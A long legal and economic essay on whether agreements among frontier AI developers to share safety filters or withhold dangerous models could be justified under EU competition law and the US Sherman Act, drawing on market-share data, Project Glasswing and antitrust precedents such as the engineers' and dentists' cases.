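Frontier developers could run the same kind of survey by asking subscribers to choose between chatbots with different prices, abilities and safety records. But the method favours problems that the public already understands. The Wolters Kluwer article points out that Dutch shoppers knew a lot about chicken farming, and that it would be odd to allow cooperation only on well-known problems. Few subscribers know how much a chatbot might help someone to make a pathogen, so their answers will depend heavily on how the survey describes the danger. An authority would look closely at those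 descriptions if the developers wrote them.

### Looser rules for the climate

Some countries have relaxed the fair-share condition for agreements that protect the environment. Britain, which is no longer part of the EU's competition system, did so in October 2023, when the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on green agreements. If an agreement helps to limit climate change, the companies may count the climate benefits to all British consumers, including those who never buy the product. The ordinary rule still applies to agreements on other environmental problems, such as river pollution. Copenhagen Economics' *Clearing the air?* notes that the European Commission did not make a similar change to its approach to collective benefits.

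Austria went further in September 2021 by amending its Cartel Act. According to the OECD's *Environmental Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2021), the amendment lets authorities presume that consumers receive a fair share of an agreement's gains if those gains contribute significantly to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The companies still have to prove the gains, but they don't need to compare them with what customers pay.

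The Dutch authority proposed a third approach in draft guidelines. It thought that customers might not need full compensation for some environmental agreements, because their own demand causes the damage and they benefit from the solution like everyone else. This argument is weaker for AI, because customers contribute less directly to the harm. Drivers pollute the air whenever they use their cars, but a person who asks a chatbot for recipes at most helps, through their subscription, to fund the model that an attacker uses to write malware.

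None of these rules covers AI safety. Extending the Austrian rule to cover it would do little to help developers, because a national exemption cannot protect an agreement that Article 101 prohibits.

Some economists and lawyers also object to counting benefits outside the market at all. The OECD cites Peeperkorn, Schinkel and Treuren, and Veljanovski, who consider it incompatible with the nature of competition law. An authority would have to weigh gains for one group against losses for another, sometimes across borders, and decide which public aims deserve priority. Those are political choices, and companies would find it harder to predict the results. Protection would exist only in markets where competitors happened to want an agreement, and companies could exploit the complexity. A regulation that applies to everyone avoids most of these problems.

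Supporters have answers to some of these objections. The OECD observes that competition authorities already handle complicated questions, such as those about digital markets, and make choices when they decide which cases to pursue. If authorities consider only what buyers say they want, they may undervalue benefits that buyers do not understand. The OECD also suggests a compromise, supported by the Commission's staff, of counting benefits outside the market, but only the part that reaches the affected consumers.

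Dolmans and Holmes argue that the environment deserves special treatment because it involves an urgent threat to humanity, very large costs to third parties, and a direct link between what companies do and the harm that results. Advocates of AI safety can claim the first two, although people disagree far more about the size of the threat from AI than about the threat from climate change. Their case is weakest on the third, because an attacker refused by one chatbot may try another, whereas a power station that burns less coal certainly emits less carbon dioxide.

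### The balance for the four developers

Suppose the developers have proved that their release ban prevents some harm. The agreement and the figures here are hypothetical. The ban weakens competition, so 50 million subscribers each pay €0.20 more a month, or €120 million a year in total. The subscribers gain €90 million a year directly because their chatbots make fewer dangerous mistakes. The public, including users, gains another €200 million a year from the harm prevented.

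The direct gain is €30 million too small, so the result depends on how much of the public gain reaches users. If users make up a share *s* of the public, and the public gain is spread evenly, they receive 90 + 200*s* million euros in total, which equals 120 when *s* is 15%.

| Users as a share of the public | Their part of the public gain | Total gain to users | Compared with the €120 million cost |
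|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 million | €110 million | €10 million short |
| 15% | €30 million | €120 million | Breaks even |
| 40% | €80 million | €170 million | €50 million over |
| Everyone's gains count | €200 million | €290 million | €170 million over |

The last row shows the result if a rule like the British one for climate agreements covered AI. The agreement would pass easily, although subscribers might still be losing money.

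Under the EU rule, the developers' lawyers would spend much of their time on the first column. The EU has about 450 million people, so 50 million subscribers are about 11% of the public. They gain about €112 million, and the ban fails by roughly €8 million. Suppose another 130 million people use the same chatbots on free plans. If free and paid plans belong to the same market, users are 40% of the public and the ban passes. Market definition, which has nothing to do with safety, would decide the case. The developers would also have to count what free users lose, such as harmless requests that the new models refuse.

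Even if the calculation favours the developers, an authority might doubt that a 15% overlap is "substantial", and the Commission has not said what percentage qualifies. The developers could reply that users are part of the public that benefits. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines*, this is an alternative way to satisfy the rule.

The cost estimate also leaves out what subscribers lose while the ban delays better models. If that loss amounts to another €0.10 a month for the average subscriber, the yearly cost rises by €60 million to €180 million. Users would then have to make up 45% of the public, so even the 40% case would fail. A developer that has just shown how much its new model improves on the old one will find it difficult to argue that customers lose nothing by waiting.

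### Valuing a catastrophe that may never happen

The €200 million figure was invented, and real safety benefits can be harder to value. Many AI researchers worry most about a disaster that has never happened, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen. A safeguard might make such a disaster slightly less likely, and someone has to decide how much that reduction in risk is worth.

Government economists have a standard way to value small risks of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay €30 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay €3 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists then say that the value of a statistical life is €3 million. This figure applies to small reductions in risk and is not an amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

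In another example, the release ban slightly reduces the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people in the EU. This benefit replaces the €200 million, and the other figures stay the same: a direct gain of €90 million, a cost of €120 million, and users who are 11% of the public.

| Fall in the yearly chance | Deaths avoided per year, on average | Value to the public | Total gain to users | Result |
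|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | €30 million | €93 million | Fails |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | €300 million | €123 million | Just passes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | €3 billion | €423 million | Passes easily |

Nobody can say with confidence which row is right. Experts might well disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of such an attack, and even more about how much one agreement between four companies would reduce it.

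An authority could reasonably refuse to use such figures, since the Commission counts only gains that it can verify. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. If the disaster in the table killed 100 million people instead of one million, reducing its probability by one in a million would be worth as much as the reduction in the middle row, and no authority could check whether the agreement had achieved it. The companies would also be choosing the numbers that excuse their own conduct. A delayed model might have helped to find a new drug or defend a hospital against hackers, so a complete calculation would also need equally speculative figures for the lives lost because of the delay.

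Refusing to put any figure on the reduction in risk amounts to valuing it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Nuclear and aviation safety regulators routinely use estimated probabilities of accidents that have never occurred. The Commission accepts that valuing better products requires judgment, and it asks companies only for the estimates and data that they can reasonably provide.

Developers would probably do better to give an authority the break-even point than a single estimate. With these figures, the ban passes if it reduces the yearly chance of the attack by at least 9 in 100,000. Independent experts may be able to say whether that is plausible, even if they can't agree on the exact risk. This will be easier if the ban covers only models that fail a test for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a non-expert make a pathogen.

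The developers could also reduce the cost to users. If the price rise were €0.15 a month instead of €0.20, subscribers would pay an extra €90 million a year, which their direct gain alone would cover. Provided that the ban did them no other harm, nobody would need to estimate the monetary value of avoiding a catastrophe.

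## Whether enough competition remains

Even if the four developers win the argument about consumers, with gains of €170 million a year against a cost of €120 million, they can still fail the last condition of Article 101(3), which requires that their agreement not allow them to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. In its Guidelines (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004), the European Commission puts rivalry ahead of efficiency. It expects companies that no longer face competition to raise prices, innovate less and spend money on protecting their position, and it thinks these losses eventually outweigh the gains.

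### What counts as remaining competition

The Commission compares competition before the agreement with competition after it. The weaker competition already was, the less an agreement has to remove before it fails this test. Market shares matter but are not decisive. In two of the Commission's hypothetical examples, the companies have about 70% of a market, the same share as the four developers, but the Commission reaches a different conclusion in each.

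In the first example, four shipping companies coordinate their schedules and prices, and prices rise by 30% to 100%. Four smaller companies remain, the largest with about 14% of the market, but they add no significant capacity, nobody new enters, and the coordinating companies keep nearly all their customers. The Commission concludes that the agreement lets them eliminate competition. In the second example, an appliance maker with 65% of the market forms a joint venture with a competitor that has 5% and a better motor. A large foreign manufacturer has just bought another small competitor, which gives it the local repair service it lacked. The Commission thinks this manufacturer's arrival will probably preserve competition.

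The developers would therefore have to show that somebody outside the agreement has both the capacity and the incentive to take their customers if they raise prices or stop improving their models. If they rely on companies that might enter later, they must identify those companies and explain why the threat of entry is real. The Commission looks at whether anyone has entered recently, how much money a newcomer would lose if it failed, and whether its technology is as good as the developers'.

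Members can also keep competing with one another. The European Commission's 2023 Guidelines allow an agreement to cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect of their products. The washing machine makers pass because they still compete on price and innovation. The 2004 Guidelines are stricter about what members may give up, since an agreement fails if it eliminates competition in "one of its most important expressions", particularly price or the development of new products. A ban on releasing new AI models might do that, though an agreement to drop one type of washing machine clearly does not.

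The Commission also tolerates a temporary loss of competition if it has no lasting effect. AI developers would struggle to prove this, since a few months can change which company leads.

Article 101(3) cannot protect an agreement that abuses a dominant position, which Article 102 prohibits. EU courts normally treat a lasting market share above 50% as evidence of dominance, and OpenAI may well have such a share.

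### Who supplies AI assistants

Two estimates of AI assistants' shares of visits differ widely. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports the analytics company Similarweb's count of browser visits in September 2026. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports estimates for July to September that include mobile apps, which the marketing agency Graphite made from Similarweb's data.

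| Assistant | Browser visits | Browser and app visits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.5% | Not included |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

ChatGPT's app explains much of the gap. Its website had 5.9 billion visits in September, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts combined web and app sessions at 61.35 billion. Neither column measures EU sales, which an authority would want to know. Browser visits also understate use of Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Windows and Office, and Claude, which many people use through programming tools.

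Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Dividing 10,000 by that total gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated, which is about 2.6 using the browser figures and about 1.5 using the figures with apps. Competition is already limited on both sets of figures, so it would take less to eliminate it.

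The shares change quickly, however. Between October 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell from 71.8% to 56.4%, while Claude's rose from 2.3% to 9.6%. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes a market of "entry, rivalry, experimentation, and rapid technological change", which no large technology company has captured.

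A real agreement would probably cover more than 70% of the market. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together receive about 93% of browser visits. Suppose a tenth of the members' customers want to leave. If the members have 70% of the market, the outsiders have to grow from 30% to 37%, an increase of less than a quarter. If the members have 93%, the outsiders have to grow from 7% to more than 16%, which takes over twice as much computing power as they have now. A shortage of chips or data centres could prevent that even if their models were excellent.

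### Other markets, other answers

AI assistants are only one possible relevant market, meaning the products and geographic area within which companies compete for the same customers. Many companies instead pay for access to a model through a programming interface (API) and build it into their own software. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 42% of the AI coding market in 2025, twice OpenAI's share.

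API customers can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, and run it themselves. Few chatbot users would consider this. Many of these models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Küsters and Kullas report that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, and that the gap between open and closed models on some benchmarks shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. The best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months.

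But customers do not switch as readily as these figures suggest. Küsters and Kullas cite research on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, where closed models handle 80% of usage although they cost six times as much on average. Some users chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better. OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of the world's model usage, so other customers may behave differently. An authority would probably count open models as competition, but give them less weight than their quality and price alone would justify.

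The developers also face a conflict with their earlier argument about necessity, which depended on outsiders being too weak to undo the ban by attracting customers with less careful models. They now need outsiders to be strong enough to keep them competing. They can argue both points if the ban covers only dangerous abilities that the outsiders' models don't yet have. An outsider whose model is six months behind can still compete for customers who want help drafting letters or writing code, even if the model can't help anyone make a pathogen.

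The four developers would find it hardest to show that enough competition remains in frontier research, the development of the next most capable models. This market has few competitors, and newcomers need huge amounts of computing power. Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share of AI chips between 80% and 92%, and say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63% of the cloud market in mid-2025. They found competition between model developers much livelier than they had predicted in 2024, partly because DeepSeek trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, a figure that covers only the final training run. They also warn that the cost of the next generation could concentrate the market again. If the four developers do most of the world's frontier research, there may be no competitor outside the agreement to push them to keep improving their models.

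### Rivals that own parts of each other

Some of these companies also own shares in their competitors. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and rights to its technology until 2032. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Google, whose Gemini competes with Claude, has also invested in Anthropic.

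Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so it has less reason to compete for ChatGPT users. Suppose an assistant earns €10 a month in profit from each customer. If Microsoft persuades a ChatGPT user to switch to Copilot, it gains €10 but bears €2.70 of OpenAI's loss as a shareholder, leaving a net gain of €7.30. If OpenAI joined the agreement and Microsoft did not, an authority should therefore give Copilot less weight as an outside competitor.

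Shishene Jing warns in ProMarket that investments and partnerships between the largest companies may weaken competition that looks fierce. Barnett (2026) is less worried because developers usually work with several large platforms at once, which makes it harder for any one platform to shut out the others. Shareholders also don't always protect their investments. In June 2026, Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder, told the US government about a jailbreak of Anthropic's new models (Masnick and Gellis 2026). The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to the models. This is only one incident, but it suggests that shared ownership has not ended the rivalry.

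### How safety rules shut out competitors

A safety agreement can also weaken the outsiders on whom this condition depends, for example by raising their costs. Suppose a test costs €2 million per model. That is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a developer with €20 billion, but 20% for a start-up with €10 million. The Commission wants certification fees to be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing. This stops the organisers from profiting, but fees can still be high if the test itself is expensive.

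The content of the test matters as well. In another of the Commission's examples, an industry body writes a safety standard that, for no objective reason, excludes a newcomer's product that performs just as well. The Commission thinks this standard is unlikely to qualify for an exemption. An AI standard would have the same fault if it required a particular filter when other methods worked equally well. Open-weight developers would object most, because they can't control what runs on their customers' computers. Their complaint would be weaker if the standard required only a result, such as refusing 99% of requests for malware. If customers can easily remove a model's safeguards, those setting the standard have an objective reason to fail the model.

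Even a voluntary standard can become unavoidable. In one of the Commission's examples, food manufacturers with 70% of sales recommend limits on fat, and the Commission expects every other manufacturer to follow because of the publicity. It still thinks the agreement is probably lawful, since companies would keep competing on price and taste and might compete to offer the least fat. Any food manufacturer can use less fat, but an AI developer might not be able to take the common test. If hospitals and banks began to buy only AI models that had passed it, that developer would lose those customers. The Commission warns that competition may disappear when nearly everyone uses a standard and outsiders cannot get effective access to it.

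Access to data or models can have the same effect.

### The dispute over Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. Instead, it offered the model to a group of companies called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Cisco among the partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised to publish lessons for the whole industry.

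Madhavi Singh, also writing for ProMarket, argued that the project might violate American antitrust law. Google could secure its browser with the model while smaller browser makers waited. The security company CrowdStrike was a member, but many of its smaller competitors were not, nor were OpenAI and Meta. Nobody had explained how Anthropic chose the members. Singh worried that the partners' shared practices would become an industry standard that kept others out. She also doubted the reason for secrecy. OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in 2019, but the harm it predicted did not occur when it later released the model.

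The last comparison no longer holds up well. By June, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 severe weaknesses in important software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026). But a real danger does not justify every restriction, and Anthropic soon loosened some of them. The partners had asked for confidentiality at the start, but in May Anthropic let them share their findings with outsiders, the authorities and the press, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports. OpenAI launched a competing programme, Daybreak, the same month. In June, Anthropic expanded the group from about 50 organisations to 150, including water and power companies. Insider.gr's *Σε πάνω από 15 νέες χώρες ανοίγει τα «φτερά» του το Mythos* adds that newcomers had to meet security requirements first.

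Days later, Anthropic offered the public Fable 5, a model based on the same technology, while keeping Mythos 5 for vetted companies. If Fable flagged a request as possible misuse, an older model answered it instead. A small security company outside the group could therefore have received weaker answers for exactly the work it wanted to do.

Under EU law, the case against Glasswing depends largely on who decided to exclude other companies. A company may generally choose its own customers, but Article 101 would apply if Google and Microsoft had helped decide which of their competitors got access. Singh describes a collective decision but gives no evidence that the partners helped choose members. The harm to competition also looks limited, since outsiders could soon turn to OpenAI and the findings no longer had to stay secret. The lack of public criteria is a stronger complaint, because an excluded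 company could not know how to qualify.

### Answers to the "moat" criticism

Critics of safety collaboration suspect that large developers are building a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Aidan Gomez, for example, objects to rules written by a few large companies, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls those companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* argues that a badly designed Glasswing could become a cartel that stifles innovation, and that a credible version would have to include the whole industry and not be led by one developer.

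The critics don't need to prove bad faith, because a developer that sincerely believes in its own safety methods will tend to write a standard that resembles them, and its competitors will then have to catch up.

Organisers can address much of this through good design. They can follow the conditions for open standards, so that any developer can take part and use the results, and they should publish their criteria for admission and for passing the test. They may still be selective for a good reason. The Commission accepted, for example, that an association of ship inspectors could admit only technically competent members.

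Independent testing keeps members from judging their competitors' products, but the testers should also recognise equivalent tests. In a 1995 case about crane hire in the Netherlands, a certification system barred certified companies from using uncertified subcontractors. The Commission suggested that such a rule might be harmless if the system was completely open, independent and transparent and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems.

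Members should also be free to exceed the standard. These safeguards don't remove the cost of passing a difficult test, but developers could reduce it by exempting models that are clearly too weak to have the dangerous ability.

### The filter and the release ban

The four developers share a filter but still compete in most respects, since they sell different models and set their own prices. They should license the filter to outsiders on reasonable terms if large customers begin to insist on it.

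The release ban is harder to defend, and much depends on how often a model fails. If one in twenty does, and its developer repairs it within weeks, the four still have a strong reason to build better models. If half of them fail, each developer knows its rivals are probably held back too, so it can slow down with little risk. An authority would also look at what happened after the agreement began. If prices rose and launches fell without the developers losing customers, the case would resemble the shipping example.

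Several changes would improve the developers' chances:

- An outside body sets the pass mark for a few named dangers and publishes it before anyone submits a model, so that members can't raise it to stop a particular competitor.
- If the laboratory has not reached a decision within 30 days, the developer may release the model.
- Members put no pressure on outsiders. Google, for example, could not refuse to host a competitor's model in its cloud because it had not taken the test.
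- The ban ends automatically if the members' prices rise sharply or outsiders lose most of their customers.

The developers could also each sign a separate contract with the same auditor instead of making a promise to one another. An article on Lawfare places this arrangement between a voluntary pause and a formal agreement. Separate contracts would make it easier for one developer to leave and so compete, but the arrangement would still fall under Article 101 if each developer signed only because it knew that the others would.

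## How American law treats a safety justification

The four developers would also have to defend their agreement in the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, American judges ask whether an agreement unreasonably restrains trade. Since 1978 the Supreme Court has rejected the defence that competition is too dangerous for an industry. A safety justification can still succeed, but the developers have to show that their agreement makes competition work better.

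### How a court chooses its test

Courts presume that the rule of reason applies, so they normally examine the market and the agreement's actual effect on competition. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about payments to college athletes, the Supreme Court (2021) explained when a judge can skip most of this work. Some agreements are plainly harmless, such as one among van companies that together have about 6% of the market. They can't raise prices by reducing output, because the companies with the other 94% will take their customers. Other agreements so obviously threaten to reduce output and raise prices that a court can condemn them under the per se rule, or after only a "quick look" at the companies' justification.

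Judges may apply the per se rule to a type of agreement only if they have enough experience with it to predict that courts would strike down all or nearly all such agreements. Price fixing and agreements to limit output usually qualify. In 1984 the Supreme Court made an exception for college football's television rules, which fixed prices and limited output, because teams can't offer a sport at all without agreeing on some things. The Court still struck the rules down after a short review.

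AI developers could rely on both of these ideas, but both arguments are weak. Developers could say that judges lack the necessary experience because no American court has judged an agreement to hold back dangerous models. However, the experience has to be with the type of restraint, and courts know output limits very well. In 1982 Arizona doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges knew too little about health care to use the per se rule, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. The comparison with sport is weak because developers already sell chatbots without an agreement to hold back models. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason, but does not consider the point settled.

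Joint testing, incident reports and shared research carry much less legal risk. Felstead doubts that they would raise serious antitrust concerns, and expects most of them to survive a lawsuit under the rule of reason.

This choice often decides the case, since no justification counts under the per se rule.

### The steps of the rule of reason

In *Ohio v. Amex* (2018), the Supreme Court used a three-step test in which the burden of proof shifts back and forth between the sides.

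The plaintiff must first prove that the agreement substantially harms competition. American Express charged shops higher fees than its rivals did and spent heavily on rewards for cardholders. Its contracts forbade shops to steer customers towards cards with lower fees (Justia, *Ohio v. American Express Co*, 2018). The Supreme Court treated shops and cardholders as one market, and the plaintiffs lost because they had not shown harm to that market as a whole. In the Mastercard case, the EU's Court of Justice was much less willing to offset shops' losses with cardholders' gains. Brunell (2018) calls the American ruling misguided but thinks its scope is quite limited.

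Most plaintiffs fail at this step. A group of professors told the Court in *Alston* that judges had decided 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977 on this ground.

**Competitive justification.** If the plaintiff proves harm, the defendants must show that the agreement also benefits competition. The NCAA, which runs most American college sport, said that its limits on athletes' pay gave fans more choice by preserving amateur sport as a distinct product. This was the right kind of argument, but the evidence was poor. The NCAA's only expert on consumer demand had not studied any standard measure of demand. He had instead interviewed people connected with the NCAA whom its lawyers had chosen. The trial judge accepted only that some of the limits might help keep fans interested. Mondaq's *With NCAA Ruling Supreme Court Opens the Door to Significant Judicial Oversight* concludes that the Supreme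 Court set a high bar at this step, and predicts that the judgment will also affect joint ventures and standard-setting.

**Less restrictive alternative.** The plaintiff must then show that the defendants could achieve the same benefit with substantially less restriction. The Supreme Court said that companies need not use the least restrictive means, because a skilled lawyer can always imagine a slightly milder agreement. The athletes still won on education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships and tutoring. These are easy to tell apart from a professional salary, so the NCAA could allow them without losing what distinguishes college sports from professional sports.

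**Balance.** If the agreement survives the third step, a court may still weigh its harm against its benefits. The Supreme Court did not list this as a step in either case, though it warned against treating the other three as a checklist. The federal appeals court that covers California treats it as a fourth step, though in a 2023 case between Epic Games and Apple the court doubted that this step adds much.

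### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The most important precedent for AI safety collaboration concerns the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members designed bridges, factories and other structures. The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants. In 1964 it adopted an ethics rule that barred members from giving a client any price before the client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. If the client chose an engineer and they then failed to agree on a fee, the client could choose another.

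The US government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but said that the ban protected the public. It argued that careful design takes more time, so an engineer who has to offer the lowest fee will be tempted to do less testing and calculation, and the client will then get a building that costs too much or is dangerous.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the trial judge could condemn the Society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether low bids led to worse engineering. Under the rule of reason, a court asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so not every reasonable argument counts as a defense. Congress decided that competition is good for the public when it passed the Sherman Act, and judges cannot reopen the question for one industry.

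The Court also thought the defence helped prove the government's case. The ban could make buildings safer only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have, so the Society was in effect admitting that it restrained price competition.

An individual client may reasonably care more about quality than price, and an individual engineer may refuse to quote a fee before understanding the project. But the Society had imposed one view on every client, including experienced ones with simple projects. The Society pointed out that Congress had told government agencies to choose engineers in much the same way. The Court answered that one buyer's decision not to seek lower prices does not entitle sellers to force the same decision on all other buyers.

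The Court also held that the danger to the public did not justify an exception. It listed cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts as other products that can seriously hurt people, and said that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An industry that believes it should be treated differently can ask Congress for an exemption, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers have done.

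Some rules about quality or safety remain possible. The Society could ask permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. The Court also noted that judges had upheld some marketing restrictions that protect people from dangerous products, provided the restrictions did not harm competition. Two justices, Blackmun and Rehnquist, wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever justify a rule by benefits other than competition, but they still voted against the Society because its ban was far too broad.

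AI developers who justify an agreement by pointing to a race to the bottom are making almost the same argument as the engineers. This argument helps prove that an agreement is necessary under Article 101(3), but in an American court it could sound like an admission that the agreement exists to suppress competition.

The developers could reply that a release ban directly stops a dangerous product, while the engineers restricted prices and hoped that safety would result. This difference makes the developers' motives easier to believe, but it may not help them much legally, because courts treat limits on output as harshly as limits on price.

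In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing. The point about people who have bought nothing is hard to reconcile with the engineers' case, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the risk is a stronger reason, since no bridge could kill millions. But the Court in *Alston* gave little reason to expect an exception. It repeated that it would not excuse a restraint for serving important social aims, and cited a 1990 case in which it had refused to excuse criminal defence lawyers who collectively turned down court appointments until the government paid them more.

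### The dentists and the x-rays

In the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists used a similar defence for restricting a service. Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the least expensive adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to send x-rays with their claims. The Federation forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the specialists around the town of Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

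The Court declined to use the per se rule, partly because it had been slow to apply it to professional associations' rules. It still ruled against the dentists because they had agreed to withhold a service that customers wanted, and a refusal to compete on service harms customers just as a refusal to compete on price does. The authority didn't need a detailed study of the market because it had shown that insurers in these areas actually could not get the x-rays.

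The dentists argued that insurers who saw only x-rays might refuse to pay for needed treatment. The Court compared this to the engineers' claim that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. It added that the evidence was weak, since the Federation had not identified any patient harmed by the insurers' decisions.

AI developers could repeat this mistake by agreeing to withhold their safety test results from customers. They might sincerely believe that customers would misread the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned that such scores are easy to misinterpret. But a hospital choosing a chatbot is in much the same position as the insurers. The developers can instead publish the results with an explanation, or each can decide alone what to disclose.

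The Federation also claimed that Indiana policy opposed letting insurers' staff evaluate x-rays. The Court held that competitors may not collude to stop a practice just because it is unlawful. A state's policy protects private collusion only if the state actively supervises the collusion. Four developers who thought a rival was breaking a state's AI safety law therefore could not agree to cut it off.

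### Benefits that work through competition

After these cases, competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition makes their products unsafe, but they can succeed by arguing that working together improves the product or makes it easier for customers to compare products. In 1979, for example, the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to blanket licences, which let broadcasters play songs by thousands of composers for a single fee. The composers' organisations set that fee jointly, but no composer could have offered such a licence alone.

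Developers can describe much of their safety work in these terms, though some of the descriptions are more honest than others.

- **Avoided duplication.** This is the easiest claim to defend. Felstead includes it among the reasons to share safety techniques, and PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists it among the efficiencies of collaboration between AI companies. It is honest as long as the joint team finds as many attacks as the companies did separately.
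- **Quality.** A shared filter that stops a chatbot from inventing drug doses makes a better product. The claim becomes strained when the only improvement is that customers can no longer buy a certain model. In *Alston* the Court warned that companies cannot escape the law by relabelling a restraint as a feature of their product.
- **Comparable tests.** If every developer runs the same test and publishes the result, buyers can compare models on safety and developers have more reason to compete on it. The engineers and the dentists did the opposite by withholding information. The claim fails if the results stay secret.
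- **Trust.** One company's accident can make people distrust all chatbots. Suppose a common safety certificate persuades five million cautious people to subscribe, while delays to new models drive away two million. Total sales rise, whereas a cartel makes them fall. But developers would need better evidence of demand than the NCAA had, and a certificate that increases trust more than it increases safety only misleads customers.

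None of these descriptions covers the harm that worries many AI researchers most, which would fall on people outside the market. Brunell mentions a prohibition in American law against considering "out-of-market" benefits. In *Alston* the lower courts weighed the benefits to fans against the harm to athletes, who were in a different market. Neither side objected, so the Supreme Court expressed no view on whether this was correct. Even if it was, the NCAA claimed a benefit to competition for fans. Protecting a patient from a cyberattack on a hospital is more important, but it isn't a benefit to competition in any market.

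Developers could try to connect the two by arguing that a catastrophe would destroy demand for AI. This is probably true, but it is strange to count a million deaths only as lost demand, and a judge might see it as the engineers' argument restated in economic terms.

American experts disagree about how far the engineers' case allows safety justifications. In a November 2026 survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, one contributor thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate safety cooperation. Another objected that weighing safety against lost competition was arguably forbidden by the engineers' case and beyond the enforcement agencies' expertise. The two may agree about a shared filter, which improves the product and so doesn't require that weighing, but they would probably disagree about a release ban.

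### When companies misuse safety standards

One contributor to the survey said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Two Supreme Court cases show how this can happen inside respectable organisations.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Steel was the usual material, but Indian Head made a plastic version. A private fire-safety association was about to decide whether to approve plastic pipe in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Steel companies said that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 new members to attend the association's meeting and vote against the proposal, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe, argued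 that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which the antitrust laws allow. The Supreme Court rejected this defense. It accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents bias from members who would profit from excluding a product.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a few people used the Society's boiler safety code against a competitor. The dominant maker of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low faced a new rival with a different design. One of the dominant company's executives was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. The company worked with the subcommittee's chairman on an inquiry to the Society, and the chairman then drafted the official answer, which suggested that designs like the rival's were unsafe.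 The company's salesmen used this answer to discourage the rival's customers. The Supreme Court held the Society itself liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though they had not acted to benefit it.

The Frontier Model Forum would face the same risk if an engineer from one member company interpreted a common test in a way that failed a competitor's model. Its good intentions as a nonprofit would not protect it. Independent testers, published criteria, and a rule barring people from interpreting the test for products that compete with their employer's would reduce the risk.

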